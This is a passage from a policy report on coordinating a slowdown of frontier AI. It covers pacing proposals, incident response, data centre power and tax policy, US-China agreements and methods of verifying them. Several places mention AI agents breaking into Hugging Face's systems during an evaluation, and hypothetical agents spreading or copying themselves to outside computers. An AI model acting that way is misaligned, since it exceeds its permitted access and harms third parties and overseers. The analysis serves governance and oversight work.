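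This order makes some sense for limits on the speed of AI development, because Britain is a modest market and a company could withhold a model from it or train elsewhere. Waiting is harder to defend for transparency and incident reporting. California introduced both without an international agreement, and a country with working rules can show others that they are practical. If every government waits for common principles before it legislates, none will have experience to bring to the negotiations.

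On 3 September 2026, five American state legislators who had sponsored frontier AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois called on frontier developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" at once (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They wanted the companies to negotiate the framework jointly and outsiders to verify it. They stressed that it would not replace government action, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

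Companies had been asking governments to impose restraint, so each side was asking the other to act. Complying with the legislators' request could also expose companies to antitrust liability, and a statement by five legislators does not protect them from it.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, by contrast, would have the United States act without waiting for anyone. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and it has not become law. Reason magazine, which opposes the bill, reports in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

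Such a ban would achieve far more than a pause by one company, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all American and would have to stop together. It would end the race among them and avoid the antitrust problem. But it could not stop a Chinese company from training a model in China. The ban would give safety researchers more time while foreign developers stayed behind. After that, its value would depend on whether other countries had joined.

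### Who acts after an accident

All these rules aim mainly to prevent disasters. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that companies and governments have neglected what happens when prevention fails. Company policies specify which test results trigger stronger safeguards inside the company, but give little indication of what other companies, cloud providers or governments should do, or what each can expect from the others.

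No single actor could handle a serious incident. Suppose AI agents break into other organisations' systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, but this time keep spreading. The developer would have to shut down its agents, and cloud providers would have to cut off any computing power the agents had taken over. Operators of power grids and hospitals might need to disconnect their systems. Regulators would have to decide whether other developers should stop similar tests. If each waits for another to act, they create the regulatory gap described earlier, and in a fast-moving attack even a short delay could add to the damage.

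The state laws cover only the first step, reporting an incident, and don't settle who does what next. Definitions of an incident also vary. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft Great American AI Act did not require actual harm in some cases where the state laws did.

Mengesha draws on three fields that have arranged such matters in advance:

- **Nuclear safety.** The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for classifying incidents, so countries do not have to argue about terms during an emergency.
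- **Public health.** The International Health Regulations oblige countries to report certain threats within a fixed time, which gives everyone the same warning.
- **Critical infrastructure.** In the United States, a designated federal agency leads each sector, such as energy, and regularly brings its owners and operators together.

AI is harder to fit into such schemes. A nuclear accident is fairly easy to recognise, but it is unclear whether a model that copies itself to outside computers and then does nothing counts as an emergency. The other fields also built up trust over decades, partly by learning from accidents.

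Mengesha proposes a registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would file plans covering what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps, such as two companies each expecting the other to warn the cloud providers. Participants could post a bond and lose it if they failed to act as promised.

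Companies have little reason to start on their own, because each participant would bear the cost of preparing while most of the benefits would go to others. They may also not want to reveal their plans to competitors and regulators. Mengesha admits that some could file impressive plans they have no ability or intention to carry out, and that a full registry could create false confidence. The paper contains no trial of the idea, so its value for AI is untested. But the scheme does not need worldwide agreement, since one government could organise a basic version with the companies in its own country. This would require scenarios, willing participants, regular exercises and a body to review the participants' plans.

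## Data centre siting and electricity policy

State and federal AI laws apply to models and their developers. But training and running those models also takes land, power lines and power plants, and the officials who decide who gets these are not the ones who administer AI laws. Few of them work on AI safety, yet their decisions affect how much computing power AI companies get and how soon.

Colossus 2, Elon Musk's data centre in Tennessee, had computing hardware that could draw an estimated 946 megawatts (MW) in November 2026. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. A site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon built for Anthropic was slightly larger than Colossus 2, at 1,037 MW, and Epoch expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to reach 2,263 MW in 2028. With Epoch's usual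 allowance for cooling and other equipment, Colossus 2 would need about 1,300 MW at its peak.

A developer needs the cooperation of several bodies to build on this scale, and they answer to different people:

| Who decides | What they control | Whom they answer to |
|---|---|---|
| Towns and counties | Zoning and building permits | Local residents |
| States | Retail electricity rates, sites for power plants, state taxes | Voters across the state |
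| Utilities | Local lines and connections | Shareholders and state regulators |
| Grid operators such as PJM | Regional planning and power markets | Member companies and federal regulators |
| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) | Transmission between states and wholesale markets | The president and Senate, who appoint its members |

### How other customers end up paying

A data centre's costs can reach other people's electricity bills in four steps:

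1. A developer asks the local utility for power.
2. The utility builds lines and substations, and builds or buys enough generating capacity.
3. The state regulator lets the utility recover these costs from its customers, usually with a profit on what it has built.
4. The regulator divides the bill among households, shops, factories and data centres.

Other customers pay too much if the regulator assigns the data centre too small a share of the utility's costs. They also pay if the data centre never opens or uses less power than its developer requested, because the utility has already spent the money.

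In PJM's region, costs also spread through the capacity market, where plant owners commit to making their plants available in a future year. Every buyer pays the same price, set by the most expensive plant that PJM needs. Extra demand therefore raises the price even for customers who use no more power than before.

In July 2026 PJM bought 138,318 MW of capacity for the year starting in June 2028. BTW Media reported that the price hit the legal cap of $325 per megawatt per day. At that price, the capacity costs $16.4 billion for the year (138,318 × $325 × 365). The *Market Monitor Report* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, the independent firm that monitors PJM's markets, attributes $6.3 billion of this to data centres.

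Data centres would pay about $2.5 billion of that $6.3 billion, based on their 21,470 MW of the forecast peak demand and a price of $325 per megawatt per day. Everyone else would pay the other $3.8 billion or so. This split is rough because utilities do not buy exactly as much capacity as the forecast peak, and some supply their own. State regulators also have exclusive authority over how the costs reach individual retail customers, according to Sidley's *FERC Charts a New Path for Large Load Co-Location in PJM* (2026).

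Many of the data centres in these forecasts do not exist yet. In the previous auction, held in December 2025, the monitor attributed $6.5 billion in costs to data centres, of which about $6.2 billion was for ones not yet built, according to Utility Dive. If a developer cancels a project, customers still pay the higher price. The US Energy Department therefore urged PJM to track whether projects open, shrink or disappear, so that PJM can charge the customers responsible (Howland, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*, 2026).

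Data centres explain only part of the rise in power prices. Wholesale power in PJM cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026, up from $76.16 a year earlier, and higher prices for the energy itself made up about $23 of that $38 increase. The monitor calculated that power would have cost $103.40 without the data centres' effect on the capacity market. The difference of about $11 would add $111 a year to the bill of a household that uses 10 megawatt-hours, if its supplier passed on the full amount. The true effect is probably larger, since the calculation leaves out any effect of data centres on energy and transmission prices.

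Pressure on PJM's electricity supply is likely to grow. Even at the maximum price, PJM fell 6,831 MW short of what it needs for a reliable supply. It expects peak demand to rise from 156,000 MW in 2026 to 183,000 MW by 2030, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), written for New Jersey's utility regulator. The increase is about as much power as twenty sites the size of Colossus 2 would use, including their cooling.

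Households and data centres have conflicting interests over how to divide electricity costs, because a fairer split for households means higher costs for data centres. The problem is also partly a coordination failure, because a data centre in Virginia can raise the capacity price in New Jersey, whose regulator has no say over whether Virginia allows it.

### Special rates and federal rules

Many states now let utilities put data centres on special tariffs, or published sets of prices and conditions. In July 2025 Ohio's regulator approved one for AEP Ohio, a utility in PJM's region. For up to 12 years, new data centres above 25 MW must pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less. AEP Ohio later said that requests for power had fallen from about 30,000 MW to 13,000 MW, so many of the earlier requests were probably speculative.

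A tariff like this protects Ohio's customers from paying for lines that nobody uses. It does much less to limit the price of capacity, which depends on demand across PJM's whole region. Monitoring Analytics proposes taking data centres out of the ordinary capacity market and having them buy from a separate auction. New data centres would have to secure new generation through 15-year contracts or pay for capacity that PJM buys on their behalf.

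In October 2025 the Energy Department asked FERC to write rules to connect data centres to the grid faster. On 18 June 2026 FERC ordered six regional grid operators to defend or revise their rules within 60 days. The order covers five subjects, including shorter studies, flexible service for large users, and preventing cost shifting. FERC called faster access to power critical to "leading the global race on artificial intelligence".

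The orders did not themselves change any tariff (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*). They also left out areas without a regional grid operator, though White & Case notes that FERC kept the Energy Department's request open for those areas. FERC did less than the Trump administration wanted, according to Sorg and Paullin (*Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, 2026). Consumer advocates from five states complained that the order to PJM failed to settle who pays for network upgrades (Howland, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*, 2026).

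PJM had already tried to write a stricter rule that would make data centres bring their own generation or accept limits. FERC rejected most of that plan in October, as Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*. FERC said that cutting off large users that lacked matching generation intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared to be discriminatory. PJM therefore could not impose the limit across its region, and no state can impose it outside its own borders.

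The grid operators filed their new proposals on 16 November. PJM proposes to study requests from large users and new power plants in a single one-year review (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026). This could match new demand with new supply, but the proposal mainly concerns how quickly data centres connect.

### Competing with tax breaks

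About 38 to 40 US states exempt data centres from sales tax on equipment such as servers, according to Robinson's *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*. Suppose two states compete for a site that is worth 10 to the state that gets it, or 6 if that state grants an exemption. The company chooses the state with lower taxes, or picks at random if taxes are equal.

If neither state offers the exemption, each has an even chance of getting the site, for an average payoff of 5. If only one offers it, that state is certain to get the site and receives 6, while the other gets nothing. If both offer it, each gets 3 on average. The states therefore face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by offering the exemption whatever the other does, so both offer it and average 3 instead of 5.

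If the exemption cost 7 instead of 4, a state that offered it alone would gain only 3 from a site worth 10, less than the 5 it could expect if neither state offered it. The two states would then be in an assurance game, and if they trusted each other, both could keep their taxes. This is much harder with 40 states. If none offers an exemption, each has a one in 40 chance of getting the site, which is worth 0.25 on average, so a state would do better by offering an exemption alone even if it cost 9.

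Tax breaks for data centres cost states a lot of money. Cobler and Mahajan (2026) report in *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break* that Texas loses more than $1 billion a year. In Washington state, the legislature's audit committee found that data centres in just three counties had saved $42.4 million in taxes over three years.

In return, states get many construction jobs but few permanent ones. Virginia's legislative auditors reported in 2024 that a typical data centre employs about 1,500 people at the height of construction and about 50 once it is running. States also do not always check whether data centres meet the conditions of their tax exemptions. Texas had audited only 20 of the 138 data centres that qualified for its sales tax exemption, and six of those 20 had broken the conditions (Cobler, 2026, *Texas’ multibillion-dollar sales tax exemption for data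 centers is growing*).

Several states have begun to retreat on their own:

- **Arizona** froze its exemption through 2029 in its 2026 budget (Priest, *Data centers dominated 2026 session*, 2026).
- **Pennsylvania**'s House voted in June 2026 to revoke the state's exemption, with support from both parties. One supporter compared the industry's rush into the state to a "gold rush" (Williamsport Sun-Gazette, *State House votes to revoke tax break for data center industry*, 2026).
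- **Washington** ended its exemption for replacement servers, and Governor Bob Ferguson has proposed ending the rest. The legislature has yet to vote on this.
- **Virginia** kept its exemption, worth about a billion dollars, but added the first statewide tax on the electricity that data centres use (Taylor, *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*, 2026).

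In a prisoner's dilemma, no state gains by being the only one to withdraw its exemption for data centres. Arizona's lawmakers may have decided that data centres are no longer worth the cost of the exemption, or that companies will come without it. In either case, a state can withdraw its exemption without an agreement with its neighbours, so the prisoner's dilemma no longer describes its situation.

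Coordination failure once explained states' tax exemptions for data centres better than it does now. In 2019 Virginia's auditors estimated that 90% of the investment by companies that received the state's exemption would have gone elsewhere without it. Since then, power has become harder to get. Collins (2026) reports in *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions* that losing the exemptions could raise a project's costs by more than 7%. A developer in a hurry might well accept that increase to get power a year sooner. Arizona's freeze on exemptions will test this, but it is too recent to have affected much construction, since large sites take years to plan and build.

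### The votes of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). Fortune counted 45 measures. *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures* (Williams, 2026) reports that voters approved bans, moratoriums and other limits. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people.

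Residents of Harwood, North Dakota, rejected a measure that would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved any large project. The vote was 325 to 105, but it was not clearly a vote for data centres. The measure would not have affected the multibillion-dollar data centre that Applied Digital already had permission to build there, and the mayor, Blake Hankey, objected to treating the result as a referendum on data centres (Greenwood, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, 2026). Supporters of the measure said a campaign against it played a major role in its defeat (Minot Daily News, *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote*, 2026).

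Forty results out of 41 probably overstate how strongly Americans in general oppose data centres, because places where residents object are more likely to hold votes. In Clarksville, Arkansas, for example, opponents forced two votes on a project's financing by collecting 425 signatures for each (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*).

Voters' reasons were mostly local. Harwood residents had worried about noise, water, air quality, traffic, electricity bills and the town's character. Capital B, a news outlet that covered the votes nationwide, also listed utility bills, water use and air pollution. Some people may have voted out of unease about AI itself, but a vote on a construction moratorium doesn't show that.

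The federal government, by contrast, is promoting data centre construction. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and to offer federal land for them. According to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact*, he said when announcing the White House accord in September 2026 that AI companies would make "massive contributions" to communities, and that the only reason to refuse a data centre was wanting to "end up being backwards and poor". Towns and counties still control zoning on most private land, so the federal government has to persuade or bypass them.

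### Ireland and the United Arab Emirates

Ireland restricted data centres because its grid could not meet their growing demand. Data centres used 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024, up from 5% in 2015, according to its Central Statistics Office. The grid operator, EirGrid, largely stopped offering new connections around Dublin, with no change expected before 2028. In December 2025 the energy regulator required new data centres across the country to provide enough generation or storage to match their own demand, and eventually to cover 80% of their yearly use with new renewable power from Ireland.

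The United Arab Emirates has sought large sites instead. In May 2025 it and the United States announced plans for a 5,000 MW AI campus in Abu Dhabi, more than twice the size Epoch expects any American site to reach by 2028. The government can offer land and power without winning local votes, but it cannot supply the most advanced chips and needs American export licences to get them.

Neither country made these choices to control the risks of AI, and most Irish data centres serve ordinary cloud computing. But a government has more leverage through control over chips than through conditions on data centres, because a company can avoid Ireland's conditions by building in Abu Dhabi, where American control over chips still applies.

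### Can siting be used to govern AI?

A data centre that uses more power than San Diego is hard to hide, even if a company trains its models there in secret. Epoch AI finds large sites, even in China, through satellite images and permits. Its *AI data centers* (2026) includes Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch estimates has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Knowing where such sites are would help inspectors check compliance with an international agreement.

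Permit delays also matter because AI computing capacity is growing quickly. The capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, if every record-breaking site opened seven months late, the largest site at any time would have half the capacity it would have had without the delay. A power shortage that delayed all American developers equally would also avoid the main problem with one company pausing alone, since no company would lose ground to a domestic rival.

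Officials who approve data centres cannot see how the chips inside are used. The same chips can train a more capable model, test an existing one for deception, or answer customers' questions, and Epoch notes that one site can do many jobs at once. A developer short of computing power could continue its capability research and cut back on safety work or serving customers instead. Limits on resources can also make AI less safe in an industry with few firms, according to a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

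Limited legal powers are a further obstacle. A town can consider noise, water and traffic, but it would probably exceed its authority if it demanded alignment tests. States have broader powers and could, for example, give their tax exemptions only to companies that let outsiders evaluate their models. A state would then be using an existing subsidy to pay for safety, though companies could decline the money, and the condition would have little effect if the state audited it as rarely as Texas audits the conditions on its own exemption.

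Control over grid connections may also matter less as sites grow. The largest campuses proposed in 2025 would build and run their own off-grid power supply, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026). Their owners would not need PJM's permission to connect, but they would still need land, and states decide where power plants may go.

### Where refused projects go

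Critics say that local refusals only move construction elsewhere, and this certainly happens. But when the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused in August 2025 to annex the land for a large data centre called Project Blue, the developer kept the site, which lay outside the city limits. The refusal led the developer to redesign the project to use air cooling instead of the city's water.

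Limits on data centres in one country can shift construction to another. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and resumed on a small scale in 2022. Developers then built heavily in Johor, the Malaysian state across the water. Singapore's pause explains only part of this boom, because Johor also had cheap land and power, and demand was rising everywhere.

These cases show that displacement occurs, but not how often. Measuring it would require tracking refused projects to see which ones their developers built elsewhere, how much later, and at what size. A count of cancelled projects is a poor substitute because developers often propose the same project in several places and drop all but one.

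Epoch's seven-month doubling suggests that refusals had not noticeably slowed the largest sites by late 2026, though this evidence is limited because most of the sites now opening got their permits before the opposition spread. But a few dozen local bans leave developers plenty of choice, since the United States has more than 3,000 counties and a developer needs only one that is willing and has power available.

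The effect of moving a planned data centre on AI safety depends on where it goes. If it moves from Arizona to Texas, the developer remains under the same federal law and can train the same model, perhaps a few months later. If it moves abroad, American regulators may lose some of their control over it. Local refusals could slow the whole industry only if they became common in the places with spare electricity. A region-wide electricity shortage like the one PJM faces could also slow the industry, even if no local government voted against a data centre.

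## Agreements between states and how they could be checked

A national law can slow every company in one country, but it does not bind developers elsewhere. Only an agreement between governments could cover both, and for the most advanced AI, the governments that matter most are those of the United States and China.

Governments face a harder version of the companies' problem. A company can sue a rival that breaks a contract, but no court can force a great power to keep a promise or admit inspectors. A company that falls behind loses customers, while a government may fear that its rival will soon be able to disable its weapons or break into its networks.

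### The security dilemma

Steps one state takes to protect itself can make another feel less safe and respond in kind. Both may end up worse off even if neither wanted to attack. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that it is most severe when attacking is easier than defending and when weapons for attack look the same as weapons for defence.

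AI fits the second condition closely. A model that finds flaws in software can help a country repair its own networks or break into someone else's, and the chips look the same either way. It is less clear whether AI favours attackers, because defenders can use the same model to fix the flaws first.

Amodei's view of China shows how the dilemma arises. He worries about a Chinese lead because China is "currently autocratic and operates a high-tech surveillance state" (quoted in the forum post *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*). He sees an American lead as a defence, but Chinese leaders cannot be sure how Washington would use it, so they have a reason to speed up. His fear could therefore make the race worse even if it is reasonable. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses him of agitating for an AI Cold War.

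### What the two governments said in 2026

After American executives called for a slowdown in September, the US and Chinese governments both rejected the idea. Trump told reporters that the United States was "leading China on AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way, according to TechRadar's feature on *Pacing the Frontier*. China's government called the proposals "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", and a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that malicious competition would disrupt the global governance of AI.

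In the essay Beijing was responding to, Amodei asked for a slowdown, but he also wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world and asked the US government to deny China advanced chips. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, think Beijing's reaction reflects its opposition to containment and may change once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

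Later that month Xi visited Washington. The United States then announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei welcomed the channel in his November essay. The channel does not slow anyone's AI development, but it could matter a great deal if agents escaped from an American test and broke into Chinese systems, because Beijing would need to know quickly that this was an accident.

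The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, without giving details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks mentioned that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

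Without a written text, neither side can check whether the other is complying, and either can later deny having agreed. Two years earlier, Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account. Bessent's version covers far more decisions but is less well documented. Both countries could also keep humans in control of military decisions while still racing to develop AI as fast as they can.

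### Chip exports and copied models

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but not consistently. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

Amodei wants much stricter controls. He calls for denying China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and for a crackdown on smuggling, remote access to chips, and theft of models, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). He reasons that democracies can slow down only for as long as their lead lasts, so a longer lead gives them more time for safety work.

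Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years, and that the American lead is far shorter than that. He recommends that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China still seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

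Export controls could help those negotiations because the United States could offer to relax them. But they also push China to make its own chips, and the more it makes, the less outsiders can learn from the sales records of Nvidia and its suppliers.

A related dispute concerns distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials defended distillation in July as a standard technique, according to Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An unnamed US official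 told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

If the official is right, Trump's objection to slowing down is weaker than it looks. A company that relies on copying can catch up with the leader but has nothing to copy once it draws level, so an American slowdown would slow Chinese companies too. If distillation is only one factor in their progress, however, they could overtake American companies.

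### Would either side accept mutual restraint?

China's willingness to sign an agreement probably depends on whether it would keep China permanently in second place. In the RAND example used earlier, the country that builds AGI first receives 100 and the other receives 20. If a disaster is worth 0 and the country behind has a 30% chance of coming first, a race that avoids disaster is worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 = 44 to that country. An agreement that preserves the current ranking is worth only 20, so the country should refuse unless it thinks the race has more than about a 55% chance of ending in disaster.

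If an agreement removes the danger, slows both sides equally and leaves their odds unchanged, it is worth 44 to the country behind and 76 to the leader. Apart from any losses from delay, both should prefer it to a race with any risk of disaster. But the leader would get 100 from an agreement that guaranteed the current ranking, so it has a reason to hold out for that one.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, also expect China to refuse permanent second place. They argue that the United States must be ready to encourage a mutual deal by threatening to throttle China's AI progress. In the example, threatening China with a loss of 15 lowers the level of risk at which it accepts a fixed ranking from 55% to about 20%. In practice, China can retaliate, as it did in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earth metals. The threat would also support Beijing's complaint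 that pacing is a form of containment.

The Chinese and American governments have so far favoured forms of cooperation that would not slow them down. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would give it a larger role in writing global rules, and the American incident channel likewise does not reduce the American lead. This suggests that each government talks about restraint at least partly to gain an advantage. It doesn't show that either would refuse an equal slowdown, because neither has formally offered one.

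### Four possible agreements

Amodei's September essay describes four agreements with China, which Parekh calls rungs. They differ in what each side would have to reveal and in how much they would slow AI.

The most modest agreement would be a ban on using AI for biological weapons, which Amodei thinks is feasible. Both governments would suffer if terrorists got AI help with such weapons, so neither gains much by letting its companies provide it. Inspectors could test whether commercial models give dangerous answers and, for models with published weights, whether a little retraining removes the safeguards. A military laboratory would be much harder to check, because adapting an existing model to biology takes few chips.

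States could also agree to have a global standards body test models before release, but Amodei thinks it would be hard to give such a body real enforcement power. It would have to confirm that a company releases the same model it submitted, which it could do by comparing digital fingerprints of the weights. It would also have to find out whether the company was keeping a stronger model for itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an evaluation, so a check just before release would come too late to prevent some accidents. A rival government could also learn from the results how useful the model is for hacking.

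The third rung is a speed limit on AI that improves itself, which Amodei considers "just on the edge of possible", in Parekh's paraphrase. He models it on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile launchers. The two countries could count launchers by satellite, but satellite images can't show which AI model wrote a piece of code. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing AI could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties.

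Amodei has proposed a US law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve its successors. Lifland estimates that if this rule applied to every improvement from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which Lifland expects would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept it up. Delaying one large training run by six weeks while other research continues gains only two or three days. These estimates are very uncertain, but if safety needs many years, as Lifland believes, such a speed limit would be far too weak even if both countries kept to it.

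To check a waiting period, inspectors would need to know which models a company's researchers and agents were using, and for what. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power used for AI research. Amodei thinks developers can evade limits on computing power more easily than limits on what models can do. However, limits on computing power have an advantage in agreements between states, because outsiders can see some of that computing power.

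Amodei does not expect a full pause, the highest rung, any time soon. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at MIRI, proposes one in detail. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws, and stop dangerous research. People could keep using current AI systems. Countries would have to register and monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s.

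Sixteen hidden H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. A cheater would therefore have to hide many more chips or find a much more efficient way to train. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would mean giving up the American lead and the benefits of better AI, and that inspections could leak secrets.

Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes a cruder agreement, which would limit how many gigawatts of new data centres each country may build. This is easier to check than a speed limit because large sites are visible. But if new chips deliver 40% more computation per watt each year, a country that keeps replacing its chips can nearly double its computing power in two years without using more electricity.

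### How inspectors could check

Leicht and Singer call the science of verification "nascent" and say it is not yet clear what is technically possible. The available methods have different weaknesses:

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | What it reveals to a rival | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Chips missing from a declared stock | Smuggled chips and secret production | Total computing power | Records and spot checks are possible now |
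| Inspecting data centres | Large sites and their power supply | Small or disguised sites, and the purpose of the work | Locations and layouts, which help an attacker | Satellites work now, and site visits need consent |
| Confirming computations | Forbidden training on monitored chips | Work on other chips | Possibly code, data or weights | Mostly at the research stage |
| Intelligence gathering | Hidden sites, purchases and plans | Small, well-guarded projects | Spying methods, if a state publishes its evidence | In use now |
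| Whistleblowers | The purpose of secret work | Small, loyal teams | Any secrets the person passes on | Depends on legal protection |

Chips are a natural place to start because few companies can make the most advanced ones. Each chip could get a serial number at the factory, and inspectors could visit a random sample. If 1% of a country's declared chips were missing, a check of 300 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

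That calculation does not cover chips a country never declared. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If 140,000 chips as fast as H100s worked together at 40% of their maximum speed, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about three weeks, which is enough to train a frontier model as the American state laws define it.

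A trusted server can also help to check where a chip is by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is no more than 150 kilometres away. Nvidia had built optional location software by December 2025. But China's internet regulator had already summoned the company that July over suspected "backdoors" in its chips, citing American proposals to track them. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. The security dilemma therefore affects verification too, because a device that reassures one government may look like spyware or a weapon to the other.

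Inspectors inside a data centre can count chips and examine the cables between them. Chips that train a large model together normally exchange far more data than chips answering separate users, but developers can reduce this difference by training across several sites with slow connections. Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to identify, because the model spends much of its computing time generating attempts at a task, which looks a lot like serving customers.

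### Confirming what a computation was for

Shavit (2023) proposed in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights they are working on. The developer would later hand over a record of the whole training run, and inspectors would repeat randomly chosen parts of the run. If the results did not match the fingerprints, the developer would have to explain what the chips had been doing.

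Repeating a computation on different hardware gives slightly different results even if nobody cheats, so a cheater could try to pass off tampering as one of these differences. *DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025) addresses this problem for models that are answering users. A model picks each word partly at random, so the checker uses the same random numbers as the provider, which leaves very few legitimate differences. In tests, about 300 tokens (words or parts of words) were enough to tell almost perfectly whether a provider had secretly substituted a cruder, compressed version of the model.

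Inspectors could use a similar test to check a claim that certain chips spent the night serving customers. The test would confirm that the answers came from the declared model, but inspectors would also need to account for all the chips' time, in case the chips also did other work. They would have to repeat the work without copying the model. One solution is a sealed computer that reports only whether the results match, but both governments would have to trust whoever built it.

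Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, found that states could eventually combine six largely independent layers of checks. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. To cheat undetected, a state would have to defeat every layer that applies. But Baker and colleagues add that nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of these technologies.

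### Spies and whistleblowers

Governments already watch each other's AI industries without permission, through satellites, intercepted messages, informants and hacking. Spying can find undeclared sites, which inspectors working from a list of declared sites cannot. But publishing the evidence may expose its source, while keeping it secret gives others little reason to believe the accusation. A spy who breaks into a developer's computers to check for cheating can also steal the model.

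Employees know things that counting chips would not reveal, such as whether a safety project is really capability research. Suppose each person on a secret project has an independent 0.5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them does is 92% with 500 people, but under 10% with 20. Reporting by employees may therefore become a weaker check when states need it most, because a secret project needs fewer human staff as AI takes over more research.

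Whistleblowers also face different risks in the United States and China. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies had signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement by mid-September, and California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. A Chinese engineer who told foreign inspectors about a secret project could go to prison. An agreement that relied mainly on whistleblowers would therefore be more likely to expose American cheating than Chinese cheating.

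Satellites and chip records may already be good enough to check a modest slowdown, such as a cap on new data centres. Checking a speed limit on self-improving AI would require the methods that are least ready. Checks also have to work quickly. In the race models discussed earlier, when firms are barely convinced of the danger, restraint collapses if cheating goes undetected for more than a few months.

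### Threatening sabotage instead of signing a treaty

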